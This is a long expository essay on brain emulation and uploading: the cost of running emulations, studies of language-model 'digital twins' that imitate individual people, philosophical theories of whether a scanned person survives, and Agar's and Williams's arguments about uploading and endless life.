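Copies of trusted people would be expensive. Allowing for learning and more efficient software, the memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory:

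20,000 chips × $2 an hour = $40,000 an hour

A highly paid professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, each hour of its thinking would still cost $8,000, or 40 times as much.

The simulation could not run much faster on such hardware, because the chips have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. That leaves 20 millionths of a second for each step at five times human speed, and one millionth at a hundred times, which is about how long a single message between chips takes. The thousandfold speed-up that Moravec imagined for his patient would need a very different kind of computer.

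Cost is a weaker objection than doubts about whether the copy would be trustworthy, because chips will get cheaper and governments might pay 40 times a normal salary for someone they could trust with a dangerous AI. Even if the original was honest and sensible, the emulation would inherit those qualities only if every stage had worked, including reproducing the brain's poorly understood rules for learning. According to the memo, uploading someone could produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

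The same doubt applies to enhancing an emulation, since making someone far more intelligent would change the brain much more than any drug does. Competitors would also have to hold back from building ordinary AI in the meantime. Researchers studying human values can already interview living people, and language models have learned a lot about those values from human writing. But what people write about their values can differ from what they do, and researchers could give an emulation the same choice under many different conditions. This could be useful if emulation arrived in time and if experimenting on a possibly conscious person were acceptable.

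The memo also estimates what $100 million spent on emulation now would achieve. It considers a future in which governments stop AI development once the danger is obvious, and use the AI they already have to help build emulations. The money would make these emulations arrive about nine days sooner. The memo multiplies three rough guesses:

0.3% chance that those nine days make the difference before the ban collapses × 1% chance of such a ban in a world where emulations would help × 10-percentage-point fall in the risk of catastrophe = 0.0003 percentage points

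The result is tiny, but it depends heavily on assuming that AI would do most of the work of developing emulation. If governments stopped AI before it could design experiments and improve the models by itself, humans would have to develop emulation over decades, and money spent now could save years. Yudkowsky and Soares want such an early halt, so people who share their view have more reason to fund emulation than the memo suggests.

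Research on emulation could also backfire by giving AI developers new ideas from the brain. By the memo's guess, neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. On those figures, the money would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year left until it arrives. Past discoveries may be a poor guide, because a complete brain map could yield one insight that matters more than the average past discovery.

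### AI as the builder of emulations

If superhuman AI comes first, it may make human emulation feasible. AI has already cut the cost of tracing neurons, and a much better system could plan the experiments, write the simulation software and correct the brain map with almost no human help.

Physical work would still limit how soon a human brain could be scanned and run on a computer. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature, so experiments on how they learn take at least that long. A careful team would then scan and emulate at least one mouse before a human, since a mistake with a human would destroy the only original. The team would have to process the human brain in about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Finishing the imaging in a year would take about 16,000 fast expansion microscopes of a kind that nobody has built yet.

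The memo gives a minimum of about six months after such AI arrives, and more than a year as the more realistic figure. By then, the decisions that emulated humans were supposed to help with might already have been made. A delay of a year or two would matter much less to someone who wants to be uploaded, because a preserved brain can be scanned later, as long as somebody keeps it cold and the AI, or whoever controls it, sees a reason to scan it.

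## A digital copy built from a person's records

A human brain emulation is probably decades away, but a chatbot that imitates a particular person is possible now. Developers can give a language model someone's messages or interview answers and tell it to reply as that person would, or train the model further on those records. Researchers have tested such copies of thousands of people. So far, the copies have been much better at resembling people in general than at resembling the individuals they copy.

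### Mindfiles

Long before these models existed, the Terasem Movement, co-founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, hypothesized that future software could recreate a person's consciousness from a detailed collection of their writings, recordings and answers. Its supporters call the collection a mindfile and the software mindware. In 2010, Hanson Robotics made an early attempt at such a copy, a talking robot head called BINA48, based on interviews with Rothblatt's wife, Bina.

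Rothblatt (2008) proposed testing the hypothesis by having two separate teams of two psychologists judge whether the copy represented the same consciousness as the original person. If the teams' judgements agreed closely enough, with a correlation of 0.8, the copy would count as a continuation of that person.

The four psychologists could agree and still be wrong, because a copy good enough to fool one of them would probably fool the other three for the same reasons. They would also see only the copy's behaviour, which doesn't settle whether it is conscious, and they couldn't tell whether its stories were true unless they had known the original well. It is much easier to test whether a copy can predict what a particular person will say or do.

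### Interviews with 1,052 people

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly represented the country's population. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on subjects ranging from childhood to views on policing. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

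The participants and their copies answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes. The participants answered again two weeks later. They gave the same answer only 81.25% of the time, so the researchers divided each copy's accuracy by its original's consistency. On average:

68.85% of answers matched ÷ 81.25% consistency = 0.85

This score is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would have earned about 0.33. Copies that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, so using the interview closed about half the gap between that score and a perfect one. When the researchers deleted 80% of each interview transcript, the copies still scored 0.79.

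In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model. With the interviews alone, it matched 69.4% of the survey answers, hardly more than in 2024. The scoring may not be exactly comparable, but this suggests the interviews limited the copies' accuracy more than the model did. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

The participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the copies made by prompting the model predicted these choices better than guessing the group's average for everyone.

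### Telling people apart

Researchers often call these copies digital twins. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia and colleagues collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 Americans and built a twin of each person. The twins matched the participants' answers 87% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when asked again.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They scored a twin's accuracy as 1 minus the gap between its answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.83. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, to see whether people who gave higher answers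 than others had twins that did the same.

| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given the person's 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers barely improved accuracy. They improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The highest correlation Peng and colleagues got with other models and settings was 0.232.

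The paper gives an example of how the correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins with more information might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each.

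Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, partly because they calculated them across many questions for each person. For example, nearly everyone might agree strongly that family matters and disagree strongly that tax forms are enjoyable. If every person's copy gave those same two answers, each copy would correlate well with its person, but the copies would not distinguish one person from another.

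Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to the real people's. The twins also correctly answered factual questions that their originals got wrong. The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues gives some reason to expect better copies. Its copies built from both interviews and surveys matched their originals on 73% of answers and a model with no personal information on only 64%. But its survey questions were probably closer to what the participants had already discussed than many of the questions in the 19 new studies.

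### Matching the group but missing the person

A set of copies can reproduce a group's average exactly while getting every member wrong. Suppose four people answer 2, 2, 6 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and their copies answer 6, 6, 2 and 2. Both groups average 4 and have the same spread, but every copy is four points off. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* by imagining the copies' answers randomly reassigned among the people, which would leave the group results unchanged but remove any information about individuals.

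Wang and colleagues found something close to this in digital twins from the 2025 dataset. In an experiment on framing (how the wording of a choice affects what people choose), the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. However, after allowing for the wording each had seen, the correlation between people's answers and those of their own twins was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments they examined was 0.028.

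A language model learns how people usually respond from the human writing it trains on, so it can often predict a group's average response without records of its members. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) used no interviews or individual training records, yet it scored 84.3% at predicting the direction of differences between groups. Such predictions may be good enough for a company testing an advertisement, but they would be little use to the lawyer's daughter if she wanted to know what her mother would have advised.

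### Copies that friends can question

Surveys don't capture someone's humour or way of writing, so other researchers have asked friends to judge copies. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built several copies of one volunteer from about 73,000 private messages spanning ten years. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the copies' replies alongside the volunteer's own. The strangers found one copy's replies more convincing than the real ones, but the friends picked the real replies most often. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes the two abilities involved, seeming human and seeming like one particular human.

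Guo and colleagues used a small model, so a larger one might fool more friends. Further training on the messages helped the copies imitate the volunteer's style, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions. Adding older messages stopped helping after about eight years' worth, possibly because the volunteer had changed. Someone making a copy therefore has to decide which period of the person's life it should match.

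A stronger copy might already be hard for friends to detect in a short chat. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built one of a team member, again from ten years of messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the real person and the copy together for up to ten minutes, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, a friend imitated the real person, and the judges chose the copy over the friend seven times.

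Brunet proposes a score for how hard two candidates are to tell apart, where 1 means that the judges do no better than chance. For the 20 rounds:

1 − |2 × 0.65 − 1| = 0.70

With so few rounds, the true figure could be much higher or lower, and neither of the team's results was distinguishable from chance. The rules also made the copy's task easier. Players had to discuss topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" These restrictions kept the game from becoming trivial, but they excluded the questions a copy would be most likely to get wrong.

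### What the records leave out

In the diary example from Zanichelli and colleagues, the copy invents a childhood memory because the diary holds too little information about its writer. The same problem can arise with much fuller records.

Suppose the lawyer nearly drowned when she was seven and never mentioned it to anyone, and another woman left exactly the same records but never had the accident. A developer who used the same method on both sets of records would get the same copy, which would have to be wrong about one of the women. A better model would make the invented childhood more believable, but the developer still couldn't use it to determine which woman the records came from.

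The accident might have left traces. If the lawyer always refused to go on boats, a good model might guess why. In their revision, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss. But a model can't infer from a dislike of boats which lake it was or who pulled her out.

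The amount of missing information is potentially huge. At ten bits a second, the rate that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, someone who spoke, typed or made choices for 16 hours a day over 80 years would produce:

10 bits × 57,600 seconds a day × 365 days × 80 years = about 17 billion bits

That is about two gigabytes. The brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, so storing just one bit about each would take 10,000 times as much space. By the same method, at one bit per character, one of Park's interviews contains about four kilobytes.

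This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Much of the brain's wiring may be similar in everyone or have little effect on behavior, and the language model supplies a lot of what people have in common. Nobody knows how much information it takes to distinguish one person from everyone else. Records might determine most of someone's character, even though they are very unlikely to determine the whole brain.

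### Whether the missing part matters

The best reply to Zanichelli and colleagues is that a digital copy of a person may not need to copy the brain. The lawyer's friends value her humour, her loyalty and her advice, which show up repeatedly in what she says and does. She has forgotten most of her childhood, but her friends still think she is the same person.

Some evidence suggests that people care more about character than memory when judging whether someone else is still the same person. In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols published a study of people whose relatives had neurodegenerative diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character made the family much more likely to feel that the patient had become a different person, while memory loss made little difference. But the study covers only how a person seems to others, and someone hoping to survive as a copy may want more than to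 seem the same.

The reply is reasonable, but today's copies don't do well enough to support it. Generosity is part of character, and copies built from hours of interviews couldn't predict how generous people would be in a simple game. One reason may be that the records mostly contain what people say about themselves. Years of recordings of what people do might work better, but nobody has tested this on many people.

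A copy also has to change in the right way. If the lawyer becomes more cautious after losing a case, a copy that keeps giving the advice she used to give will become less like her. Brunet expects even a good copy to follow a different path from the original, because the two will have different experiences. He thinks the best possible copy "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself".

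### A test of both claims

The existing tests with friends can't settle this disagreement. Wellyanto's team banned questions about shared memories, and Guo's team excluded immediate relatives. A better test would need the original person to be alive and willing to take part:

1. Researchers ask the lawyer and her sister separately about events they both remember but that appear nowhere in her records. They keep the answers secret.
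2. Developers build one copy from the lawyer's records and another from those of a lawyer of similar age, background and politics.
3. For several months, her family and colleagues exchange messages with her and with both copies, without knowing which is which. They can ask anything.
4. She and the copies make decisions in new situations, some involving real money. She faces some of the same decisions again later, so that the researchers can measure her own consistency.

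If Zanichelli and colleagues are right, her copy will fail on the secret memories however good the model is. It may invent answers or say that it doesn't know. If it gets many of these memories right, and the other lawyer's copy doesn't, her records contain more than Zanichelli and colleagues suppose.

If her copy failed on the memories, that would not refute the reply. The copy might still predict her decisions almost as well as she repeats them herself, and her family might still recognise her in it after noticing that it had got a holiday wrong. Both sides would then be right, and whether the copy was good enough would depend on what people wanted it for. But if it predicted her decisions no better than the other lawyer's copy did, the records would have captured neither her character nor her memories.

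## Whether a scanned person survives

A copy good enough to convince the lawyer's family might be no use to her if she died when the technicians made it. Suppose scan-and-copy works perfectly. Her emulation has her memories and character, it is conscious, as functionalists expect, and when it wakes up it is sure that it is her. Whether she has survived may still depend on facts that make no difference to the emulation itself. The case comes in three versions:

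- **One copy:** the scan destroys her brain, and technicians run one emulation.
- **Surviving original:** the scan leaves her unharmed, and technicians run one emulation.
- **Two copies:** the scan destroys her brain, and technicians run two emulations on separate computers.

### What the main theories imply

On psychological theories, a person persists through an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits, in which each stage causes the next. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that this seems to favour uploading, because the upload's mental states would resemble the lawyer's and result from them, much as her mental states today resemble and result from yesterday's. If that is all it takes to go on existing, the single copy is her.

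Two copies create a problem because one person can't be identical to two. If the lawyer were the same person as each copy, the copies would be the same person as each other, yet one might be reading in London while the other slept in Leeds. Psychological theorists therefore usually add that the chain must not branch. Under this rule, neither copy is her. The rule also seems to imply that a harmless scan would end her existence, since she and the emulation would both continue the chain. A theorist can avoid this by requiring the chain to continue in her living brain, but then no upload could be her.

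Olson defends a biological view that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. The animal in the lawyer's chair has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If the lawyer were something else, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and she could never work out which one she was. An emulation is not an animal, so she dies if the scan kills the animal and survives if it doesn't, however many copies are running. If surgeons moved the upper part of her brain, which does her thinking, into another body, the animal would stay behind. Olson accepts that she would stay behind too, though most people think she would go with the transplanted part.

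Under the closest-continuer theory, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, a person continues as whatever later being is most closely continuous with them, provided that it is close enough and no other being is equally close. The theory gives the answers many people want when there is only one copy and no original, or when the original survives. If there are two equally good copies and no original, however, the person survives as neither.

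Other philosophers think identity is a further fact, beyond any physical or psychological continuity. Some believe, for example, that each person is a soul. The question of whether she survives would then have a true answer in every version, but nobody could discover it, because a copy would claim to be her whether or not it had her soul.

| Theory | One copy | Surviving original | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
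| Psychological, no branching | She survives | She survives as neither | She dies |
| Biological | She dies | She survives as the original | She dies |
| Closest continuer | She survives | She survives as the original | She dies |
| Further fact | Unknowable | Probably as the original | Unknowable |
| Psychological, branching allowed | She survives | She survives as both | She survives as both |

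The last row is the view of Michael Cerullo, who argued in 2015 that consciousness continues wherever a person's psychological structure continues, with one stream for each copy. The copies share a past but become separate people as soon as their experiences differ. On this view, running a copy on a second computer doesn't kill anyone. But Cerullo can't mean that each copy is "the same person" as the original in the usual sense, because then the two copies would be one person. If he means only that the lawyer has two successors who each have everything that ordinary survival provides, his view is close to the one Derek Parfit had already defended.

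*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* permits branching by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. If the lawyer is like the novel, she can exist in two computers at once. This view is hard to square with how people think about death. A novel survives when someone burns one copy, but if someone deleted one of the two emulations after they had lived apart for ten years, a person with her own friends and memories would be gone.

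### Parfit's teletransporter

Parfit's best-known example, from *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, is a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on its lip. Some people think this is a fast way to travel, and others think the traveller dies.

In Parfit's story, the operators then install a new scanner that leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart. With a few days to live, he talks by video to his replica, who promises to love his wife, bring up his children and finish his book. This consoles him only slightly. It seems obvious that they are two people, since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Parfit still argues that destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival.

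His main argument uses a brain operation instead of a scanner. People have survived with only half a working brain. Suppose that both halves of Parfit's brain can do everything the whole can, and surgeons put each half into the body of one of his identical brothers. There are four possibilities:

1. Parfit doesn't survive. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and he asks how a double success could be a failure.
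2. He survives as the first brother. But nothing about the first makes him a better candidate than the second.
3. He survives as the second brother, which faces the same objection.
4. He survives as both. But they are two people, who could live on opposite sides of the world and forget each other's faces.

Parfit thinks the best description is that neither man is him, but that this hardly matters. His relation to each man contains everything it would have contained if the other transplant had failed, and in that case he would have survived. He compares regarding division as death to regarding taking a drug that doubles your remaining years as death, except that with division the extra years are lived at the same time.

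On this view, what matters is the relation Parfit calls Relation R. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) defines it as "a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause". The lawyer has this relation to the emulation in all three versions, so she should regard each as roughly as good as ordinary survival, including the two-copy version, in which, strictly speaking, she no longer exists.

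David Lewis tried to defend the idea that identity matters. As Parfit describes Lewis's proposal, two people share the early part of a life and separate when it divides. But then the number of people now sitting at the lawyer's desk depends on how many copies technicians make of her next year.

Bernard Williams raised a different problem for rules against branching. He argued that whether a future person is you should depend only on the relation between the two of you. Parfit illustrates this with a traveller whose replica wakes up on Mars. If scientists near Jupiter later build another replica from the same data, a rule against branching implies that the traveller on Mars then ceases to exist, though nobody around him notices anything. Parfit later replied, in *Persons, bodies, and human beings* (2007), that identity can depend on outside facts, just as being an only child depends on having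 no siblings. That seems logically right. But a child who gains a brother only stops fitting a description, so the comparison reassures only someone who already agrees that identity isn't what matters.

A reader can accept Parfit's verdict on division and still refuse to be scanned, because each brother receives half of a living brain, whereas the emulation receives only information about a brain. To extend that verdict to scanning, Parfit needs the further claim that any cause of psychological continuity is as good as the usual one. He supports it by comparison with artificial eyes. If they gave a blind person reliable visual experiences, the person would be seeing, even though the cause was unusual. But the comparison assumes that the patient is the same person before and after the treatment, and the lawyer is asking whether that is true of someone who is scanned.

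### A series of small changes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a series of imagined cases called the Combined Spectrum. Scientists have recorded every cell in the brain and body of the film star Greta Garbo at age 30. In the mildest case, they replace a few of Parfit's cells with cells like hers, and he wakes up with a few of her apparent memories and a new liking for acting. They replace more cells in each later case, until in the last they destroy his body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter.

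Parfit clearly survives if the surgeons replace none of his cells, and the replica of Garbo at the other end of the range clearly isn't him. Anyone who thinks there is always a definite answer must therefore believe in a sharp line between the two, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. No experiment could find the line, because asking the person who woke up would reveal only who they believed they were. Parfit finds such a line incredible unless people have souls or something similar. He concludes that "Is it me?" is an empty question in the middle cases, because someone who knew exactly which cells the surgeons had replaced, and what the resulting person was like, would know everything there was to know.

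An upload could fall in the middle of a series like this if modellers filled gaps in the scan with data from other people's brains. If they filled 2% of the lawyer's memories and traits this way, the upload would be slightly less like her, as she might be after a mild stroke. If they filled 98%, they would have made somebody else with a few of her memories. At 50%, there may be nothing more to discover about whether she survived, but she could still care a great deal about which half they kept.

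### Chalmers's arguments for and against

Chalmers gives an argument for each side. The pessimistic one starts from the surviving original:

1. If the scan leaves the lawyer alive, the emulation isn't her.
2. If the emulation isn't her in that case, it isn't her when the scan destroys her brain either.
3. So she doesn't survive a destructive scan.

The first premise is natural to accept, because the woman who walks out of the clinic will expect to keep her house and her friends. Supporters of Nozick deny the second premise, since destroying the brain removes the emulation's rival. Chalmers thinks the optimist's better reply is to treat the scan as a division. The woman and the emulation would then both be continuations of the lawyer who was scanned, like Parfit's brothers, although this doesn't settle which of them keeps the house.

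The optimistic argument begins with gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of her brain every month with circuits that do the same job, and finish after 100 months:

1. She survives each monthly operation, so she survives all 100.
2. If she survives gradual replacement, she also survives when the surgeons replace everything at once.
3. So she survives an instant, destructive upload.

Anyone who denies that the patient survives monthly operations faces the same question about smaller and smaller replacements, until losing a single neuron might be fatal. Ordinary cell death would then be frightening too. In the Combined Spectrum, many harmless-looking steps can still end in somebody else, but those steps also change the patient's mind, whereas these operations preserve her memories and character. Chalmers adds that a single stream of consciousness could continue through the whole process,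 which he considers an extremely strong reason to think the original person survives.

The move from gradual to instant replacement is weaker. Chalmers imagines speeding the operation up from years to hours, minutes and seconds, and can't see at what speed the outcome would change. But he admits that, at some speed, the surgeons would replace so much of the brain from one moment to the next that continuity of consciousness becomes less certain. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old brain to the new one. He instinctively leans towards optimism, but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading, and would happily choose it.

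Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi are pessimistic about both instant and gradual uploading. In a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they object that an instant upload would require the person to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between, which ordinary objects don't do. They think gradual uploading faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Schneider also argues that a mind can't simply be a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, and an equation doesn't have experiences or sit in a room. This is a good objection to treating a person as a type. It has less force against Parfit, who doesn't think anything has to travel from the brain to the computer for the result to be as good as ordinary survival.

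### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Wiley and Koene address people who think, as many do, that gradual replacement preserves the patient while scan-and-copy merely makes a duplicate. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. Between the two they place instantaneous replacement, in which a tiny device sits beside each neuron, learns its job, and takes over when someone flips a master switch. The argument then runs:

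1. Scan-and-copy differs from instantaneous replacement only in the distance between the old brain and the new one.
2. Distance makes no difference to identity.
3. Instantaneous replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed.
4. Speed makes no difference to identity.
5. So the patient survives both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or neither.

The point about distance is strong. Even a device touching a neuron is in a slightly different place, with its centre some 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre away. Over the whole brain, these small shifts add up:

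86 billion neurons × 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres = 860 to 8,600 kilometres

If moving the brain's functions this far in tiny jumps is harmless, it would be strange for moving them across an operating theatre to be fatal. This would also answer much of Schneider and Corabi's objection, but they are willing to say that the tiny jumps are a problem too.

Wiley and Koene apply the same reasoning to speed. If slow replacement preserves the patient and instant replacement doesn't, then either a tiny increase in speed must at some point kill her, or some speeds must produce a mixture of two people. They see no evidence for either and think it simpler to suppose that speed doesn't matter.

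A critic should deny that gradual and instantaneous replacement differ only in speed. The important difference is how much of the working brain carries over at each step, and speed matters only because it affects this. During gradual replacement, almost all of the brain that was working a moment ago remains, and each new device works with the old neurons for a time, whereas instantaneous replacement leaves none of the old working brain. A choir that changes one singer a month can be the same choir after ten years, because each newcomer rehearses with singers who were already there. If all thirty singers resigned at once and the manager hired thirty others who had learned every habit from recordings, the new choir might sound the same, but it would be reasonable to call it a replacement.

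Wiley and Koene could reply that the finished brains are identical, so nothing in them could make one the patient and the other a stranger. But Chalmers's example of the molecule-for-molecule twin shows that a matching structure isn't enough, and identity over time may also depend on history. Wiley and Koene could also ask what happens if surgeons replace half the brain at a time. The critic can reply, as Parfit does, that some cases in the middle have no definite answer, and that this doesn't show the cases at the two ends are the same.

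Denying that step saves the distinction between the two procedures, but doesn't show that the distinction should matter to the patient. Both procedures preserve her memories and character, and both end with an artificial brain, so she has no reason to prefer one if she only wants her psychology or the human animal to continue. Gradual replacement is safer only if she wants a working brain to continue throughout, whatever it is made of. Chalmers would point to the unbroken stream of consciousness as a reason to prefer it. Yet patients survive deep cooling during heart surgery, when activity in the cortex stops but the brain remains, so a break in the stream isn't normally fatal.

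### Surveys of philosophers and the public

Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers reports, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further fact. The survey asked about teletransportation with new matter, and their theories influenced their answers strongly:

| Group | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 38% | 31% |
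| Supporters of a psychological view | 67% | 22% |
| Supporters of a biological view | 12% | 70% |
| Supporters of a further fact | 33% | 47% |

David Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 and included a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. A little over half of those who answered it chose death, and a little over a quarter chose survival. Uploading probably did worse than teletransportation because people can doubt both that the emulation would be conscious and that it would be the same person. Almost nobody doubts that a replica on Mars would be conscious, since it has a living brain.

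In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in Finland published studies of public attitudes to uploading, in which 952 participants read about a scientist transferring his mind to a machine. People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about purity, condemned the transfer more strongly. People familiar with science fiction were more likely to approve. In a later study, the group found more approval among people with manipulative, self-interested personalities. These findings may help predict who would campaign for a ban, but they aren't evidence about whether the scientist survived, because disgust is not a guide to whether someone remains the same person.

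Approving of someone else's upload is also different from wanting one. There is better evidence about attitudes to long life in general. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 38% of American adults said they would want treatments that let them live to at least 120 and 56% said they wouldn't, although 68% expected most other people to want them. Those treatments would extend life in the same body, so the share who would accept a destructive scan is probably lower.

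Even if people disagree about whether an uploaded person survives, someone will have to decide who repays their mortgage. In a study described by UC Santa Barbara, the psychologist John Protzko and colleagues asked whether obligations such as debts follow a mind into a new body. Some people assigned the debt to whoever had the mind, some to whoever had the body, and others split it between the two. Lawyers, accountants and bankers leaned more towards the body.

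### Agar's bet

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that even someone who thinks uploading would probably work should refuse it. He models the choice on Pascal's wager, in which Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss. Agar's version turns on whether Searle was right that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. The same reasoning applies to doubts about identity, so the table combines them:

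| Choice | If the upload would be conscious and her | If it would not |
|---|---|---|
| She uploads | A long digital life | Death |
| She refuses | The rest of her biological life | The rest of her biological life |

Agar thinks the gain from a successful upload is smaller than it looks and the loss from a failed one is larger. He expects that by the time anyone can upload a person, medicine will offer much longer, healthier lives and implants will offer many of the mental improvements that uploading would bring. A person who refused to upload would then get most of the benefits without the risk, and one who uploaded and died would lose much more than a person who dies today.

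The strength of this argument depends on how much biological life the person has left. Suppose, crudely, that all good years count equally. Uploading is then the better bet if:

chance that she survives × years as an upload > years left if she refuses

If a successful upload would give her 200 years, the chance of survival has to exceed the figure in the last column:

| Her situation | Years left if she refuses | Chance needed |
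|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with today's medicine | 40 | 20% |
| Healthy, with the medicine Agar expects | 150 | 75% |
| Terminally ill | 1 | 0.5% |
| Already dead, with her brain preserved | 0 | Anything above zero |

To get a rough figure for the chance, she might use the philosophers of 2020, who chose survival over death by about one to two. That gives one in three. If the engineering also had an even chance of working, her overall chance would be about 17%:

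1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

If her chance of surviving the scan is 17%, she should refuse it while she is healthy and accept it if she is dying. Counting philosophers' opinions is a poor way to find the truth about identity, but a dying patient should still accept even if the true chance were 1.7%.

Agar's advice therefore suits healthy people in a rich future much better than people who are dying now. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* takes the opposite side, arguing for brain preservation. It describes people a century from now wondering why their grandparents rejected preservation and uploading, and blaming "ignorance and superstition". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Agar's argument depends on the loss of biological years, and a person who waits until death to have her brain preserved gives up none. She might still lose money or, if she has to end her life early to have her brain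 preserved in good condition, some weeks or months.

Preservation also lets her put off choosing a theory of identity. Chalmers imagines technicians making a series of uploads from one stored brain as scanning improves, and later reviving the brain itself. A pessimist about uploading would regard only the revived person as the original. She could leave instructions to wait for revival, if she thinks it will ever be possible, or to start scanning after a certain date. Revival may require a preservation method that, unlike Nectome's, doesn't kill every cell.

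The sums leave out the possibility of a bad life. If a digital existence could be much worse than death, even a dying patient might sensibly refuse. They also give strange results for very long lives. If an upload would live for a million years, the sums imply that a healthy person with 40 years left should accept a destructive scan with a one in 20,000 chance of survival. Most people would think that reckless, partly because they doubt that the last 999,000 years would be worth as much as the next 40.

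### Whether endless life would be worth having

Williams argued for that doubt in a 1973 essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She has taken a drug that stopped her ageing at 42, and she is 342 when the play takes place. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought that people avoid death for the sake of categorical desires, meaning desires that give them a reason to go on living. The lawyer's wish to finish a book or see her daughter grow up is one of these. Her wish to avoid toothache is not, because it is conditional on her being alive. He argued that an endless life would be worth wanting only if she remained herself and still had categorical desires. If her character stayed the same, he thought, everything that could happen to a person of that character would eventually have happened, and she would be bored. If her character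 kept changing, the desires that made her want to go on would disappear, and she would have little reason now to care about the person she would eventually become.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can may never want to climb it again. But people return to good food, music, sex and prayer, and enjoy them again if they leave enough time in between. Fischer also thinks critics hold endless lives to an unfair standard, since ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living. People also expect their characters to change a lot between 20 and 70, and 20-year-olds don't usually see this as a reason to die young.

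Fischer's point about pleasures is persuasive for a few thousand years, but harder to judge after that because nobody has any experience of such a long life. He is less convincing on change. A woman of 70 usually has memories and attachments from when she was 20. After 100,000 years, an upload might have none from her first century. She would have moved along something like Parfit's spectrum and become someone else, without dying on any particular day. Parfit would say the lawyer now has less reason to care about that later person than about herself next year. Engineers might change an upload so that she never felt bored, but Williams would reply that she still had reason to be.

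Philosophers also split on whether they would choose immortality. In the 2020 survey, about 45% of those who answered said they would and 41% said they wouldn't.

Williams's objection does little to weaken the case for escaping death at the usual age. He believed that death is normally bad for someone who still has categorical desires, such as a woman dying at 60 with a book half written. If he is right, extra years eventually lose their value, though perhaps only after much more than 200 years, and this limits how much a healthy person should risk for them. Elina Makropulos could stop taking the drug when she no longer wanted to live. An upload could end her life only if whoever ran the computer let her switch herself off and didn't restart her from a backup.

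## A society of digital people

Whoever ran an upload's computer would control much of her life, including whether she could end it. If there were millions of digital people, their lives would also depend on wages, laws and how many copies competed for the same work. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out in detail how emulated humans, which he calls ems, would live if companies could make them cheaply. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asked how a world of digital people could become much better or much worse than ours.

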